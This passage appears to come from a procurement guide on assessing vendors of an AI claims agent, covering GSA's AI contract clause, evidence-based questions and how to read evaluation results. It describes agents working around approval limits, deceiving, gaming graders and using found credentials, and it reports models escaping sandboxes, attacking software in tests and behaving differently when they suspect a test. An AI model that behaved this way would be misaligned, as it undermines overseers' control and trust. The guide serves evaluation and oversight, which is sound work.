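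The most disputed feature of the June draft was the range of companies it covered. According to Letson, Fuentes and Delmare (2026), in *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors*, the duties had to pass down the whole supply chain, to developers, operators, integrators and service providers that might have no contract with the government. Lawyers call this flowdown. The prime contractor, which signs with the government, must write the same duties into its agreements with the companies it relies on.

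*Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) reported that more than 75 comments had arrived by the August deadline. Nvidia objected that the publisher of an open model would have to accept duties over government data that it might never receive. Since such publishers couldn't comply, the clause would in effect shut their models out of government work. PSC (2026), a trade association for contractors, likewise called these obligations unworkable and asked for a phased timetable.

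Palantir, which sells a platform that runs other companies' models, urged GSA to withdraw the rule entirely, calling it irrational to hold a platform responsible for everything that another company's model does in use. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, an association of firms that sell to the government, argued that contractors can answer only for what they control. It said they could not guarantee, for example, the amount of "intermediate-step disclosure" that the draft required, meaning records of what a system did on the way to its answer.

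These companies were all arguing for lighter duties on themselves, but the problem they described is real, and bidders B and C both have it. Palantir's argument is weaker for the deployed product, because an integrator chooses the instructions, tools and approval steps, which strongly affect how an agent behaves. If only the model's developer is answerable for behaviour, nobody is answerable for the part the integrator built.

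GSA published the final text at the end of September as a class deviation, a departure from its published regulations that covers a whole category of contracts. Koses (2026) explained in January, in *GSA Acquisition Regulation (GSAR) Class Deviations in Response to Executive Order 14275*, that GSA's purchasing staff may use a deviation's new language immediately, must use it from the effective date, and keep using it until GSA withdraws it or writes it into the regulations after formal rulemaking with public comment. The effective date for this clause was 19 October 2026. On 27 November, *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (Zava, 2026) still described the clause as a deviation with formal rulemaking to follow. A company that copies the wording now should keep a dated copy, because the official version may change.

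### What the final clause covers

The clause applies when the government buys a chatbot, agent, document tool or similar product in which an LLM is a material feature and receives or produces government data. According to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, the clause is self-deleting where it has no purpose, for example when a contractor uses an LLM only on its own internal systems. The clause expressly includes productivity tools, so it could cover an agent inside an office suite even if M-25-22 exempts the suite.

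GSA also settled which companies the clause covers. The final version drops the June draft's definitions of developer, service provider, integrator and operator, and defines subcontractors by whether they handle government data. The prime contractor must pass the clause on to subcontractors that design, develop, deploy, operate or monitor AI for an LLM that processes such data. Nvidia had asked for something similar in its comment: "Obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship."

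If a federal agency were buying the claims agent, the new test would treat the three bidders differently. Bidder A would be the prime contractor. Bidder B sends each claim to its developer's servers, so the developer would be handling government data and B would have to pass the clause on to it. Bidder C runs its model on its own machines. The model's publisher never sees a claim and would probably have no obligations under the clause, so C alone would be responsible for how the model behaves.

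The prime contractor must use its best efforts to vet and oversee the subcontractors it chooses, and must be able to show that it did, with attestations from the subcontractors and records of its own checks. It must also report a material violation of the clause to the contracting officer within 72 hours. An attestation has the same weakness as any security questionnaire, because the company is describing itself. But it gives the buyer a named signatory at the developer, which bidder B's customers usually don't get.

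The clause overrides any conflicting vendor policy or terms of service, including click-through terms that users accept. This is one of its more useful features for a private buyer to copy. Otherwise, the insurer might spend a month negotiating the right to test B's agent, and then a claims adjuster might accept standard terms that forbid testing. One sentence in the contract can establish in advance which document takes precedence.

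### How "unbiased AI" became "reasonable efforts"

The June draft carried over the "unbiased AI principles" from the executive order, along with a ban on embedding "partisan or ideological judgments" in a model. Several commenters objected to the term as vague. Will (2026) reported in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* that the final clause drops most of this language. The contractor must use "reasonable efforts" to design, train and configure the LLM so that it answers factual questions, puts accuracy and objectivity first, and acknowledges uncertainty where the evidence is incomplete.

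This is a duty to try, so a wrong answer is not in itself a breach. That suits the technology, because no developer can promise that a model will never get a fact wrong. It also makes records more important, because a vendor can best show reasonable efforts with dated evidence of what it tested and changed. The insurer is looking for the same evidence. A buyer who uses the phrase for an agent's behaviour could also list the minimum efforts it expects, such as testing every approval limit before launch.

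Some of the old language remains. Will (2026) reports in *‘Hallelujah’* that vendors must still provide documentation and testing methods tied to the principles if the government asks. The government also keeps the right to run automated assessments for bias, truthfulness, safety, "unsolicited ideological content" and any other factor it chooses. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, supported testing for bias but said she didn't know exactly what "unsolicited ideological content" means. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology thought an official could still use the softer wording to pressure a vendor, though less easily than before.

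The open-ended part of that list is the most valuable for a buyer interested in alignment. An agency could name "works around an approval limit" as one of its factors and test for it. The insurer can write the behaviour it is worried about directly into its contract, which would also spare the vendor the uncertainty McSherry complained of.

### Records of what an agent did

The clause's paragraph on agents comes closest to alignment. According to Zava, it requires the contractor to supply a summary of the intermediate actions the system recorded, the models that handled each request, the sources it retrieved and the access human reviewers had. The government must be able to get this through a documented interface, with an audit trail for administrators.

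Such a record would have made the split settlement visible, because it would list both offers a few minutes apart under the same claim. Someone would still have to read the record or write a rule to search it for split payments.

The paragraph has limits, some of which address the Coalition's objection. It covers only what the system performs and records. If a required capability doesn't exist when the contract starts, the vendor may make its best effort to build it and offer an interim arrangement. The clause also describes the summary as "not a faithful explanation of the model's internal reasoning", so the summary can show that an agent split an offer but not why.

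Zava suggests pulling one of these summaries during the pilot and checking it for omissions. That seems well worth an hour, since most products in the AI Agent Index gave users no detailed trace.

### Guidance from outside the United States

The European Union has optional model contractual clauses for AI that public buyers can attach to a contract. The March 2025 version has a full set for systems that the EU's AI Act classes as high-risk and a lighter set for the rest. The full set requires the supplier to manage foreseeable risks, test the system before delivery, keep logs, allow for human oversight and document its work. These requirements are broader than the American concern with bias, but the risks they cover are mainly to health, safety and fundamental rights. A supplier could manage those risks carefully without testing whether its agent respects a spending limit.

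British guidance on AI in procurement, reissued in February 2025, offers more basic sample questions about whether a bidder used AI to write its tender and whether the service itself relies on AI. Neither question gets the buyer any test results. Asking about the tender is a reasonable response to the drafting software described in the previous section. Asking about the service belongs at the top of any buyer's list, since a company can't ask about an agent it doesn't know it is buying.

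The Open Contracting Partnership's guide, described in an earlier section, has no legal force. A buyer would use it before writing the request for proposals, not as part of the request.

### The American texts against the four requests

The table compares the three American texts with the four requests, then with the three subjects where one would expect them to be strong.

| Subject | M-25-22 | M-26-04 | GSA clause |
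|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation results | Vendor's test procedures; detailed results if the vendor runs the tests | Card with benchmark scores; bias results if the agency needs them | Documentation and test methods on request |
| Access for the buyer's own tests | Required, using data the vendor hasn't seen | Evaluation tools, if the agency needs them | Right to run automated assessments |
| Incidents | No general reporting duty | A way for users to report biased outputs | Notice of material violations of the clause |
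| Model changes | Advance notice of new features, for agencies to consider | Updated disclosures, for agencies to consider | Notice of harmful changes; reasonable efforts to give early access to a successor |
| Data | Limits on training with agency data | No terms | Secure deletion at the end, including fine-tuned weights |
| Origin | Preference for American AI | Disclosure of foreign training, if the agency needs it | Foreign-control rules, with exceptions for some open models |
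| Bias | No specific test | The main subject | Right to test for it |

The original guess is right about the documents. All three texts have detailed terms on at least one of data, origin and bias, but none requires a vendor to show how often its agent breaks a rule to finish a task. The terms on reporting incidents are also narrow. A user can report a biased answer under M-26-04, and a contractor must report a violation of GSA's clause, but two polite emails that get around an approval limit wouldn't obviously count as either.

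M-25-22 gives agencies better testing conditions than most private buyers ask for. GSA's clause lets the government assess safety, and it requires notice when a change materially weakens a model's guardrails or behavioural constraints. Agencies could learn a lot about alignment under these terms if they have good test cases. Otherwise they will probably test for accuracy, because that is what their staff know how to measure.

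It is too early to know which kind of agency is more common. GSA's clause has been mandatory in new contracts for less than two months, and nobody has had time to publish a record of what agencies asked for under it or what vendors provided.

In the meantime, the insurer can use the rules by asking each bidder whether it has offered the same product to a federal agency since December 2025. A bidder that has should already have an acceptable use policy and a card, and it may have a bias report and a description of what it added to the model. It can send those the same day. The insurer then needs to request only what the agencies didn't, starting with the results of any test in which the agent could not finish its task without breaking a rule.

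## How to write a question that a stock answer cannot satisfy

If the insurer words that request as "How do you test your agent's behaviour?", it will probably get three paragraphs about rigorous testing and a commitment to safety. Some of this may be true, but it is a stock answer because a bidder that had tested nothing would write much the same thing.

A question helps the buyer only if vendors that have done alignment work answer it differently from vendors that haven't. The surest way to get different answers is to ask for evidence, so that a vendor can answer only by providing a dated document, a number or access.

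### Why the cost of an answer matters

The economics paper *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) considers the same problem in hiring, where employers can't see how able an applicant is. Any applicant can claim to be able, so employers learn nothing from the claim. A degree can be informative if it takes able applicants less effort than others, because then only the able ones find it worth getting.

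Spence's applicants choose what to show, but in Rothschild and Stiglitz's *Equilibrium in Competitive Insurance Markets* (1976), the side that knows less designs the choice. An insurer can't see which customers are likely to have accidents, so it offers a cheap policy with a high deductible (the part of a loss the customer pays) and an expensive one with a low deductible. Customers who expect few accidents tend to pick the cheap policy, and their choice reveals their risk. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2001) calls this screening.

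An insurer buying an AI claims agent can screen vendors by requesting something that a vendor could send in ten minutes if it had done the alignment work, but would otherwise have to forge or spend several weeks producing. The insurer probably already screens its own policyholders this way.

Careful written answers used to pass this test to some extent, before software began drafting them. Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, measured what happened to a similar signal on Freelancer.com, where people bid for small coding jobs with a price and a short proposal. Before language models were common, making a proposal one standard deviation better tailored to the job improved a worker's chances as much as lowering the bid by $26, when bids ranged from $30 to $250. Employers had good reason to value tailoring because it predicted successful work, but it no longer did after language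 models spread.

Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied a one-click proposal-writing tool that the same site launched in April 2023. After the launch, the correlation between tailoring a proposal and getting a reply from the employer fell by 52%. Employers relied more on workers' past records, and Cui and colleagues warn that this may favour established workers over newcomers.

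Vendors' questionnaire answers have probably lost value in the same way, although an insurer's contract is very different from a small website job. The employers' reaction also suggests that a buyer who stops believing written answers may choose the best-known vendor, and bidder B would then lose however carefully it had tested. An evidence request gives a little-known vendor another way to prove itself.

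### The difference in numbers

In this example with invented figures, 300 of 1,000 vendors have done alignment work and 700 haven't. An insurer asks each of them "Do you red-team?", and 98% of the 300 and 90% of the 700 say yes. Many of the 700 aren't lying, since they may count an afternoon two colleagues spent testing whether the product would swear.

The insurer then makes a different request: "Send your last red-team report, with one failure, its fix and the retest." This time 80% of the 300 send it, but only 5% of the 700 do.

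| What the vendor does | Did the work | Didn't | Chance that this vendor did the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says yes to "Do you red-team?" | 294 | 630 | 294 of 924, about 32% |
| Says no | 6 | 70 | 6 of 76, about 8% |
| Delivers the report | 240 | 35 | 240 of 275, about 87% |
| Doesn't deliver it | 60 | 665 | 60 of 725, about 8% |

Before asking anything, the insurer would have put the chance that a vendor has done alignment work at 30%. A yes barely changes that estimate, while a delivered report nearly triples it. A no would be as informative as a missing report, but only 76 vendors in 1,000 answer no.

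The odds that a vendor did the work start at 3 to 7, and each answer multiplies them by the ratio between the two groups' percentages. For a yes, the ratio is 98/90, or about 1.09. For a delivered report, it is 80/5, or 16, which gives odds of 48 to 7 (87%). Adding more weak questions doesn't help much. Ten yes answers would raise the chance to only about 50%, even if they were independent. In practice, a vendor that ticks yes once tends to tick yes throughout, so the true figure would be lower.

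Nobody has measured these percentages for real vendors. A large error in the 80% would not change the conclusion much. If only 40% of the vendors that did the work could deliver a report, a delivered report would still mean a 77% chance that the vendor had done the work. The 5% matters more, and it could rise as vendors learn what buyers want.

### Rules for wording

An evidence request should name a document and ask for its date. If the document predates the insurer's first contact, the vendor can't have written it to please the insurer. OpenAI's (2026) system card for its GPT-6 Astra model is a good example of a dated document, with a log of later changes. One entry, for 29 September 2026, records a new appendix on always-on agents built on the model.

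The request should also name the version of the product and of the model it runs on. OpenAI published a system card for GPT-5.4 Thinking that didn't cover GPT-5.4 Pro, so a vendor that used Pro could have sent a genuine card for the wrong model. Purdue University puts a box for the version at the top of its questionnaire.

The buyer should then ask about a failure the vendor found in testing and what it changed as a result. Anyone who tests an agent seriously finds failures, so a vendor with none to report probably hasn't looked very hard. In one of Purdue's sample answers, staff tried to trick a chatbot into revealing confidential salaries. It failed in two of ten attempts, and the vendor adjusted the chatbot's instructions before release. Purdue rates this answer as strong, and it is much better than the weak sample, which relies on the underlying model's built-in safety features. But the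 vendor doesn't say whether anyone repeated the ten attempts after the fix. The new instructions may do nothing, or may block only the exact wording the testers used, so the buyer should also ask for the retest results.

Purdue's checklist also requires vendors to attach or link supporting evidence and to note the relevant page.

A buyer can also ask who could stop a release and when they last did. In *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel*, O'Brien (2025) reported that Zico Kolter, who chairs the panel, said it could request delays until the company had put certain safeguards in place. Kolter declined to say whether the panel had ever halted a release or required changes to one, because its proceedings are confidential. His answer establishes that the panel has this power, but he could have given the same answer whether or not the panel had ever used it.

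Eleven months later, OpenAI gave a much more useful answer when it held back a model called GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) quotes the company's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". The model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that against unauthorised behaviour. A buyer can follow up on this answer because it includes a model, a date, a reason and a person to ask.

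The reason for a delay matters because not every delay is about alignment. In August 2026, OpenAI slowed work on the earlier GPT-6 Astra because it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Further tests confirmed the concern, and OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that the model could find and exploit unknown security flaws without a person guiding each step. This concern is mainly about what people might do with the model, and it reveals little about whether the model respects an approval limit. When Anthropic announced a six-week delay on 30 November, it feared both misuse by bad actors and unauthorised actions by the model, such as hacking, according to Johnson's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026).

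These companies were under heavy public pressure at the time, and OpenAI announced its September delay the day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump. A buyer shouldn't assume that either company had always been so cautious. Bidder B has no say over its developer's releases, but somebody at B decided the claims agent was ready to send email. The insurer can ask who that was and whether they ever withheld approval.

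Buyers should also ask what the vendor did not test. A vendor can give only general cautions unless it has run tests and knows roughly what they left out. In another of Purdue's samples, the vendor states that it has tested its product only in the engineering department and will run new tests before expanding to the humanities. In the weak version, the vendor says the product "should work well for any department" because the model has general knowledge.

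Finally, the buyer should require a reason for any missing document. In its October 2025 questionnaire, the ACLU asks for copies of any model card or system card, and for an explanation if there are none. It does the same for red-team reports and audits. The reason determines what the buyer does next. If the vendor answers "we haven't tested that", there is a gap in the work. If the answer is "the developer won't release it", the buyer has to take the request to the developer. If it is "our lawyers need a confidentiality agreement", the problem takes a day or two to resolve.

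The same questionnaire has a weak version of the red-teaming question. In the security section, the ACLU asks whether the system has undergone "red teaming, penetration testing, or adversarial testing" of its generative AI features, with boxes for yes and no. A vendor that had only hired people to break into those features could truthfully tick yes. The bias section is better because the vendor must state, for each evaluation, who ran it, what data and metrics they used, when it took place relative to launch, and what decisions followed. The insurer could copy those four questions and replace bias with "working around a restriction".

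### Six common questions, rewritten

Buyers' guides often cover the right subject but leave the request for evidence out of the question. *Questions to ask AI suppliers* (2026), an Australian government guide, suggests asking "How has the system been tested for this type of use?" but puts "Evidence of testing, not just assurances" in a separate list of things for the buyer to check. A vendor that sees only the question may reply with assurances, so the simplest fix is to ask for the evidence in the question itself. The Open Contracting Partnership's *Tips for evaluating AI proposals* similarly lists "known failure modes" as something to evaluate. A buyer could turn that into "Send your list of known failures in this version, with the date you found each one and whether you have fixed it."

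The table does this for six questions that the insurer might ask a bidder. The substantive answers are invented, and two of the stock answers follow Purdue's weak samples.

| Common question | Stock answer | Rewritten question | Substantive answer | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do you red-team? | Yes, regularly. | Send the last red-team report for this version, with one failure, its fix and the retest. | Report of 12 May, version 3.2. The agent sent an unapproved offer in 6 of 80 tries. We moved the approval check into the email tool, and the retest found none. | Did the retest use the same 80 cases or new ones? |
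| Do you follow responsible AI principles? | Yes, safety is central to everything we do. | Send the rules this agent should follow, and one case where it broke a rule. | Two pages, dated 3 February. Rule 7 forbids splitting a payment. The agent split one during a test in April. | How did you notice? |
| Is there a human in the loop? | Staff oversee the AI to prevent any issues. | Which actions need approval, what enforces that, and how often did reviewers refuse last month? | Any offer above the customer's limit. The email tool blocks it until someone approves. Reviewers refused 31 of 640 in October. | What does the agent do when no reviewer replies? |
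| Who is responsible for AI safety? | Our governance committee oversees every release. | Who can stop a release, and when did they last do so? | Our head of product, who kept automatic emails switched off from 4 to 25 March because the agent was choosing wrong recipients. | Can we see the message that announced the delay? |
| What are the product's limitations? | AI can make mistakes, so users should check its output. | What would we rely on that you haven't tested? | Claims with more than one claimant, and anything not in English. | Can we keep those switched off until you have tested them? |
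| Do you monitor the AI in use? | Yes, around the clock. | How many alerts came in last month, who read them, and what did one of them lead to? | 47 in October, all read by two engineers. One alert showed the agent retrying a blocked email, so we limited retries. | Who reads an alert on a Saturday night? |

The follow-ups are worth asking even after a good answer. If the vendor retested with the same 80 cases, it may have fixed those cases and little else. The question about reviewers who don't reply brings up the $8,000 claim, which a bidder might never have considered.

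It helps to ask these questions on a call with someone who built the product. GovRAMP's *Asking Your Providers About AI* (2026) recommends bringing in the provider's product owner, "an engineer who knows how it works, not a sales contact". An engineer who worked on the fix can usually explain it in a few minutes, including what they tried first that failed. A salesperson may have to find out, which is fine, but a vendor that can't find anyone who remembers the test has a problem.

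Six questions are enough for most purchases, because someone at the insurer has to read the answers. Six is too many for a tool that only suggests spellings.

### Objections

A small vendor may have done honest work and kept few records. Suppose only 40% of the small vendors that did the work can send a proper report, and the other invented figures stay the same. A missing report then lowers the chance that a small vendor did the work from 30% to about 21%, compared with 8% for vendors in general. The insurer should therefore be slower to reject a small bidder for lack of a report, and accept rougher evidence. A dated bug ticket, a spreadsheet of test cases or an email thread about a failure is often more convincing than a polished PDF, because nobody wrote it for a customer.

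Purdue allows vendors without a formal procedure to describe a planned approach and how they will validate it. This is fair, but a plan is easy to write. The insurer could instead give the bidder two weeks to run 20 test claims and send the results. Even a company of five people can manage that, and one that cares about the contract probably will. The results would be evidence about the product, but not that the vendor had tested anything before the insurer asked.

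Confidentiality can also be a good reason to refuse. A red-team report may contain the exact wording that made an agent misbehave, and publishing it would help attackers. The report may also name other customers. If a non-disclosure agreement isn't enough, the insurer can offer to have its staff read the document on the vendor's premises or on a view-only website, without keeping a copy. The vendor can black out the attack wording and leave the date, the number of attempts, the failures and the fix. If the vendor still refuses and can't explain what harm remains, the insurer can reasonably treat the report as missing.

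The most serious objection is that vendors will learn to produce the document. If buyers start requesting a red-team report with one failure and one fix, somebody will sell a template that includes a small, harmless failure. In the invented example, if the share of vendors able to send a convincing report despite having done no alignment work rose from 5% to 40% of those that had done none, receiving a report would raise the chance that a vendor had done the work to only about 46%. Cover letters lost much of their value in a similar way, starting within a month of the tool's launch.

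Three things slow this down. Some vendors will find that the easiest way to produce a convincing report is to run the test, in which case the request has improved the product, whereas the degree in Spence's basic model doesn't make anyone better at the job. The buyer can also vary the request by choosing which failure to ask about, such as "the third failure in the report" or "the one that took longest to fix". Finally, the buyer can include a detail of its own that no template would contain, such as the $5,000 limit. The share still won't stay at 5% forever, so buyers should expect to rewrite their questions every year or so and to rely more on tests they run themselves.

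Buyers may also punish candour. Suppose bidder B reports 12 failures in 400 tests, and bidder C reports none in ten. A buyer who counts failures will prefer C. But B's failure rate is about 3%, while C's could be much higher, since an agent that failed 26% of the time would still get through ten independent tests without a failure about one time in twenty. If the buyer rewards C, B will learn to run fewer tests or describe them less fully, and next year's answers will be less informative.

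The insurer can prevent some of this by stating in the request for proposals that bidders will not lose marks for a failure they found, fixed and retested. GovRAMP counts a provider's candour about a product's risks and limitations as part of a strong answer. Some failures should still count against a bidder. If B's agent sent unapproved offers in testing and B launched it anyway, the insurer should mark B down for launching it, however openly B reported the problem.

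## Asking for evaluation results

Bidder B's agent failed 12 of 400 tests, a rate of 3%. But suppose an adjuster replied promptly in 360 of those tests, and all 12 failures came from the other 40. Then the agent works around the limit in 30% of the cases that worry the insurer, and the 3% mostly reflects how many easy cases B included.

The insurer asked for a number and got a correct one, so B wouldn't have hidden anything. To get a useful number, the insurer has to choose which kinds of misbehaviour it wants results for and ask for enough detail about each test to see what the number covers.

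### Four behaviours to ask about

Developers test their models for many things, including whether a model would help someone make a weapon. The tests that matter most for a claims agent cover deception, reward hacking (getting a good score without doing the work), exceeding permissions, and acting against instructions.

| Behaviour | What it could look like at the insurer | A simple test |
|---|---|---|
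| Deception | The agent records a telephone approval that never happened | Give it a claim it can't finish, ask for a report, and compare the report with the log |
| Gaming the grader | It closes difficult claims as "withdrawn" to raise its daily count | Set a target that is easier to fake than to meet, then check the closed claims by hand |
| Exceeding permissions | It finds an adjuster's password in a file and approves its own offer | Leave a working password where the agent can read it but has no reason to use it |
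| Acting against instructions | It splits a payment after being told not to | State the rule, withhold the adjuster's reply, and count the splits |

The categories overlap. The two offers of $4,000 could belong in either of the last two rows, depending on how the insurer worded its limit. If a vendor has run the test, it doesn't matter which row it picks.

Three of these tests deliberately give the agent a task that it can't complete honestly, or can't complete easily, because an agent that can finish its work within the rules has little reason to break them. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, once created such a task by accident when it misconfigured a cybersecurity test, making it impossible to solve. The model kept trying to cheat, and eventually ran code on an outside internet service to try to get into AISI's testing infrastructure. The attempt set off a security alert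 but did no damage. The test with an $8,000 claim and no adjuster puts the agent in a much milder version of the same situation.

Some vendors might instead offer the model's answers about what it would do, which are easier to get but close to worthless as evidence. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, studied an Anthropic model that had tried to attack real people's software during one of AISI's tests. In simulations of the situation, the model frequently attacked even when, if asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other companies. The insurer should therefore ask the vendor what the agent did in a test, and disregard what the agent says about approval limits.

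Large developers already publish results for most of the items in the table. For example, the contents list in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) follows the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, a model Anthropic released in November 2026. The list includes reward hacking during training, impossible tasks, sandbox escapes and honesty. A bidder that uses this model could find the relevant pages in an afternoon.

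Those pages cover the model without the bidder's additions, which can affect its behavior. Anthropic found that an earlier version, Mythos 5.1, was less honest under pressure than its other recent models and more often followed some system prompts with instructions to lie. Integrators write the system prompt, so if B's instructions tell the agent to describe every first offer as final, only a deception test with those instructions in place will show whether the agent lies to claimants.

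### The details that make a number readable

For each misbehaviour test, the insurer needs to know the task set, the number of trials, the scoring method, the model version, whether safeguards were on, and the result for the previous model.

The task set comes first because of the problem with B's 3%. The vendor should state how many tasks there were and how many gave the agent a reason to misbehave. Three sample tasks and a count by type are enough, because a test is less useful once its contents are public and later models may learn from them.

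A low failure rate is stronger evidence when it comes from more trials. If an agent fails none of 30 independent trials, its true failure rate could still be nearly 10%. If it fails none of 300, the rate is probably below 1%. (Dividing 3 by the number of trials gives roughly the highest failure rate consistent with a clean result at 95% confidence.) The insurer should also ask how many trials used the same task, because a model can respond differently each time. A vendor that ran 20 claims 20 times each has 400 trials but has tested only 20 claims.

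Each test also needs a way to decide what counts as a failure, whether that is a person, a simple program that searches the email log, or another AI model that reads the transcripts. AISI used an automated monitor to look for cheating and checked it against examples that people had identified. The monitor could still miss cases, so AISI described its results as lower bounds. A vendor with a similar monitor should know roughly how many failures it misses. If it catches three failures in four, a reported failure rate of 3% means a real rate of about 4%.

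The model version can be hard to pin down because one model can have two names. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that both products are the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology and is open to all users, while organisations have to apply for Mythos. An insurance product would almost certainly run on Fable, but the Mythos results are still relevant because safeguards against hacking and biological weapons probably have little effect on how the model handles an approval limit.

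The insurer should ask for results with the safeguards off, which show what the model tends to do, and with them on, which show what a customer would experience. If an agent tries to send 50 forbidden emails and a filter stops all of them, the product works, but only because of the filter. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 states that the company tested the model as an agent without the additional safeguards that it applies in production.

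The same card compares Opus 5.5 with earlier models, including where it did worse. In the agent tests, Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests at the lowest rate of the models Anthropic evaluated. Comparisons like this help the buyer judge the results, because hardly anyone outside the field knows whether 3% is good. Including unflattering comparisons is also a modest sign of honesty.

### Reading a real result

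Help Net Security's November 2026 article on the launch of Mythos 5.2 includes a good result to practise on. Anthropic deliberately weakened a sandbox, a closed environment where software can run without affecting anything outside it, and recorded how often its models used credentials or files from outside. Mythos 5.2 did so in 3.1% of scenarios, Opus 5.5 in 3.3%, and the older Mythos 5 in 39%.

An outside partner had seen similar behavior in Mythos 5.1, which exploited a sandbox flaw to read files it wasn't supposed to reach. Anthropic rated that incident as low severity.

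The fall from 39% to 3.1% is the most informative result. Even if Anthropic had run only 50 scenarios per model, the failures would have dropped from about 20 to two, far too large a difference to be chance. The gap between 3.1% and 3.3% isn't meaningful. Showing that a difference of 0.2 percentage points was real would take tens of thousands of scenarios per model, so a bidder that advertises the newer model as safer than Opus 5.5 on this evidence is overselling it.

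The precision of the 3.1% also depends on the number of scenarios. If it comes from one failure in 32 scenarios, the true rate could be anywhere from almost zero to 16%. With 31 failures in 1,000, it would be between about 2% and 4.5%. A buyer who wants to rely on the figure should look up the number of scenarios in the system card and check whether each was attempted once or several times.

Anthropic made this sandbox easy to escape, so the figure measures what a model does when there is a gap. It isn't the rate of escape in daily use, because a model wouldn't find such a gap on most working days or in a well-built sandbox.

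For the insurer, the result means a claims agent built on Mythos 5.2 or Fable 5.2 should be much less likely than one built on Mythos 5 to use a password it happens to find. Anthropic's test doesn't measure the behaviour in the insurer's example, where the agent never left the system it was given. An agent could score 0% on the test and still split every large offer. Both behaviours probably come from the same tendency to treat a restriction as an obstacle, so an improvement in one is some reason to expect an improvement in the other, but the 3.1% sandbox rate can't be used to calculate how often an agent would split settlements.

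A rate of 3.1% would also be quite high for this purpose. If it carried over, and no adjuster replied on 20 large claims a week, the agent would work around the limit about 32 times a year.

These are all Anthropic's own measurements. METR, an independent evaluator, has reviewed some of the company's safety claims, which the next section covers.

### When the model knows it is a test

Help Net Security also reported that, compared with other recent Claude models, Mythos 5.2 more often expressed suspicion that it was being tested. Anthropic acknowledged that this makes the model's real behaviour harder to predict. Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. The worry is that the measured behaviour may be real but unrepresentative, like that of a driver who slows down for a speed camera.

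AISI tested a version of the model before release and found that it considered the possibility of being in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026). However, a model can consider this possibility without changing its behavior.

Anthropic's own measure comes closer to behaviour. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) explains that an investigator examines the model's internal states in each transcript of an automated audit, and a judge scores the transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the model treated the situation as a test and this shaped a concrete choice. Mythos 5.2 reached that score in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

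The post's main complaint is that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much awareness changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction. That seems fair, because a buyer can learn from the system card that awareness influenced something in 43% of the transcripts, but not whether the model behaved better because of it.

A better evaluation score doesn't necessarily mean that a model was better trained. When AISI reran the test in which Claude Mythos 5 had targeted real people, newer Claude models attacked less often, but they also said more often that they were being tested. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether better training or evaluation awareness explains the improvement. Both organisations have examined the behaviour closely, so a buyer who has only the published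 score is unlikely to be able to settle the question.

OpenAI's *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) found an effect in the opposite direction. It compared safety tests with similar decisions in real use, focusing on long tasks in which an agent comes across a warning, restriction or obstacle and has to decide what to do. All six models did worse in the tests.

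Telling an agent only that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it what the evaluation was for made a large one, and the direction depended on whether the stated purpose was correct. The models that most often guessed the purpose wrongly had the biggest gaps between tests and real use. For example, a model that thinks the test is a puzzle about getting past an obstacle may try to get past it, even though it would have stopped and asked in real use.

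This finding favors OpenAI, which measured its own agents, and deciding which real decisions are "comparable" to a test takes some judgement. Still, it means that a buyer can't just lower every good score by a fixed amount. The insurer could ask, "In how many runs did the model mention that it might be in a test, what did it say the test was checking, and what was the failure rate in the other runs?"

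A vendor that reads its transcripts can answer this, but a model may recognise a test without writing that down. And if it mentions that it may be in a test in 96% of 400 runs, only 16 runs are left for comparison. The insurer should therefore also ask how often the same behaviour occurs in real use. Bidder B has other customers, and some of their reviewers must have failed to reply on a Friday afternoon. B can search its logs for those claims.

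Realistic test material also helps. An old claim with the names changed may not show the model that it is being tested, whereas a claim from "Test Customer 7" does. For this reason, AISI has built a tool that simulates realistic working environments, based on an open-source testing program called Petri.

Bad evaluation results deserve more weight than good ones. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat misbehaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning shows that it believed the situation was simulated. In their study, Mythos 5 often reached that belief through invalid arguments. An agent that ignores an approval limit because it has decided, on bad grounds, that the claimant is imaginary could do the same with a real claimant. If a vendor explains away a failure with "it knew it was only a test", the insurer should ask what stops the agent from mistaking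 a real claim for a test.

The developers don't claim to have solved this. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) combines fixed tests with two other methods: monitoring during training and use, and adversarial auditing, in which investigators stress-test a model's alignment. A vendor that relies on one fixed test suite should be able to explain why it thinks that is enough for its product.

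### When training hides the behaviour

Many current models write out their reasoning before they act, and monitors read it. A monitor that sees "no adjuster has replied, so I'll send two smaller offers" can raise an alert before the emails go out. AISI says it is typical for one advanced AI agent to review the actions and reasoning of another.

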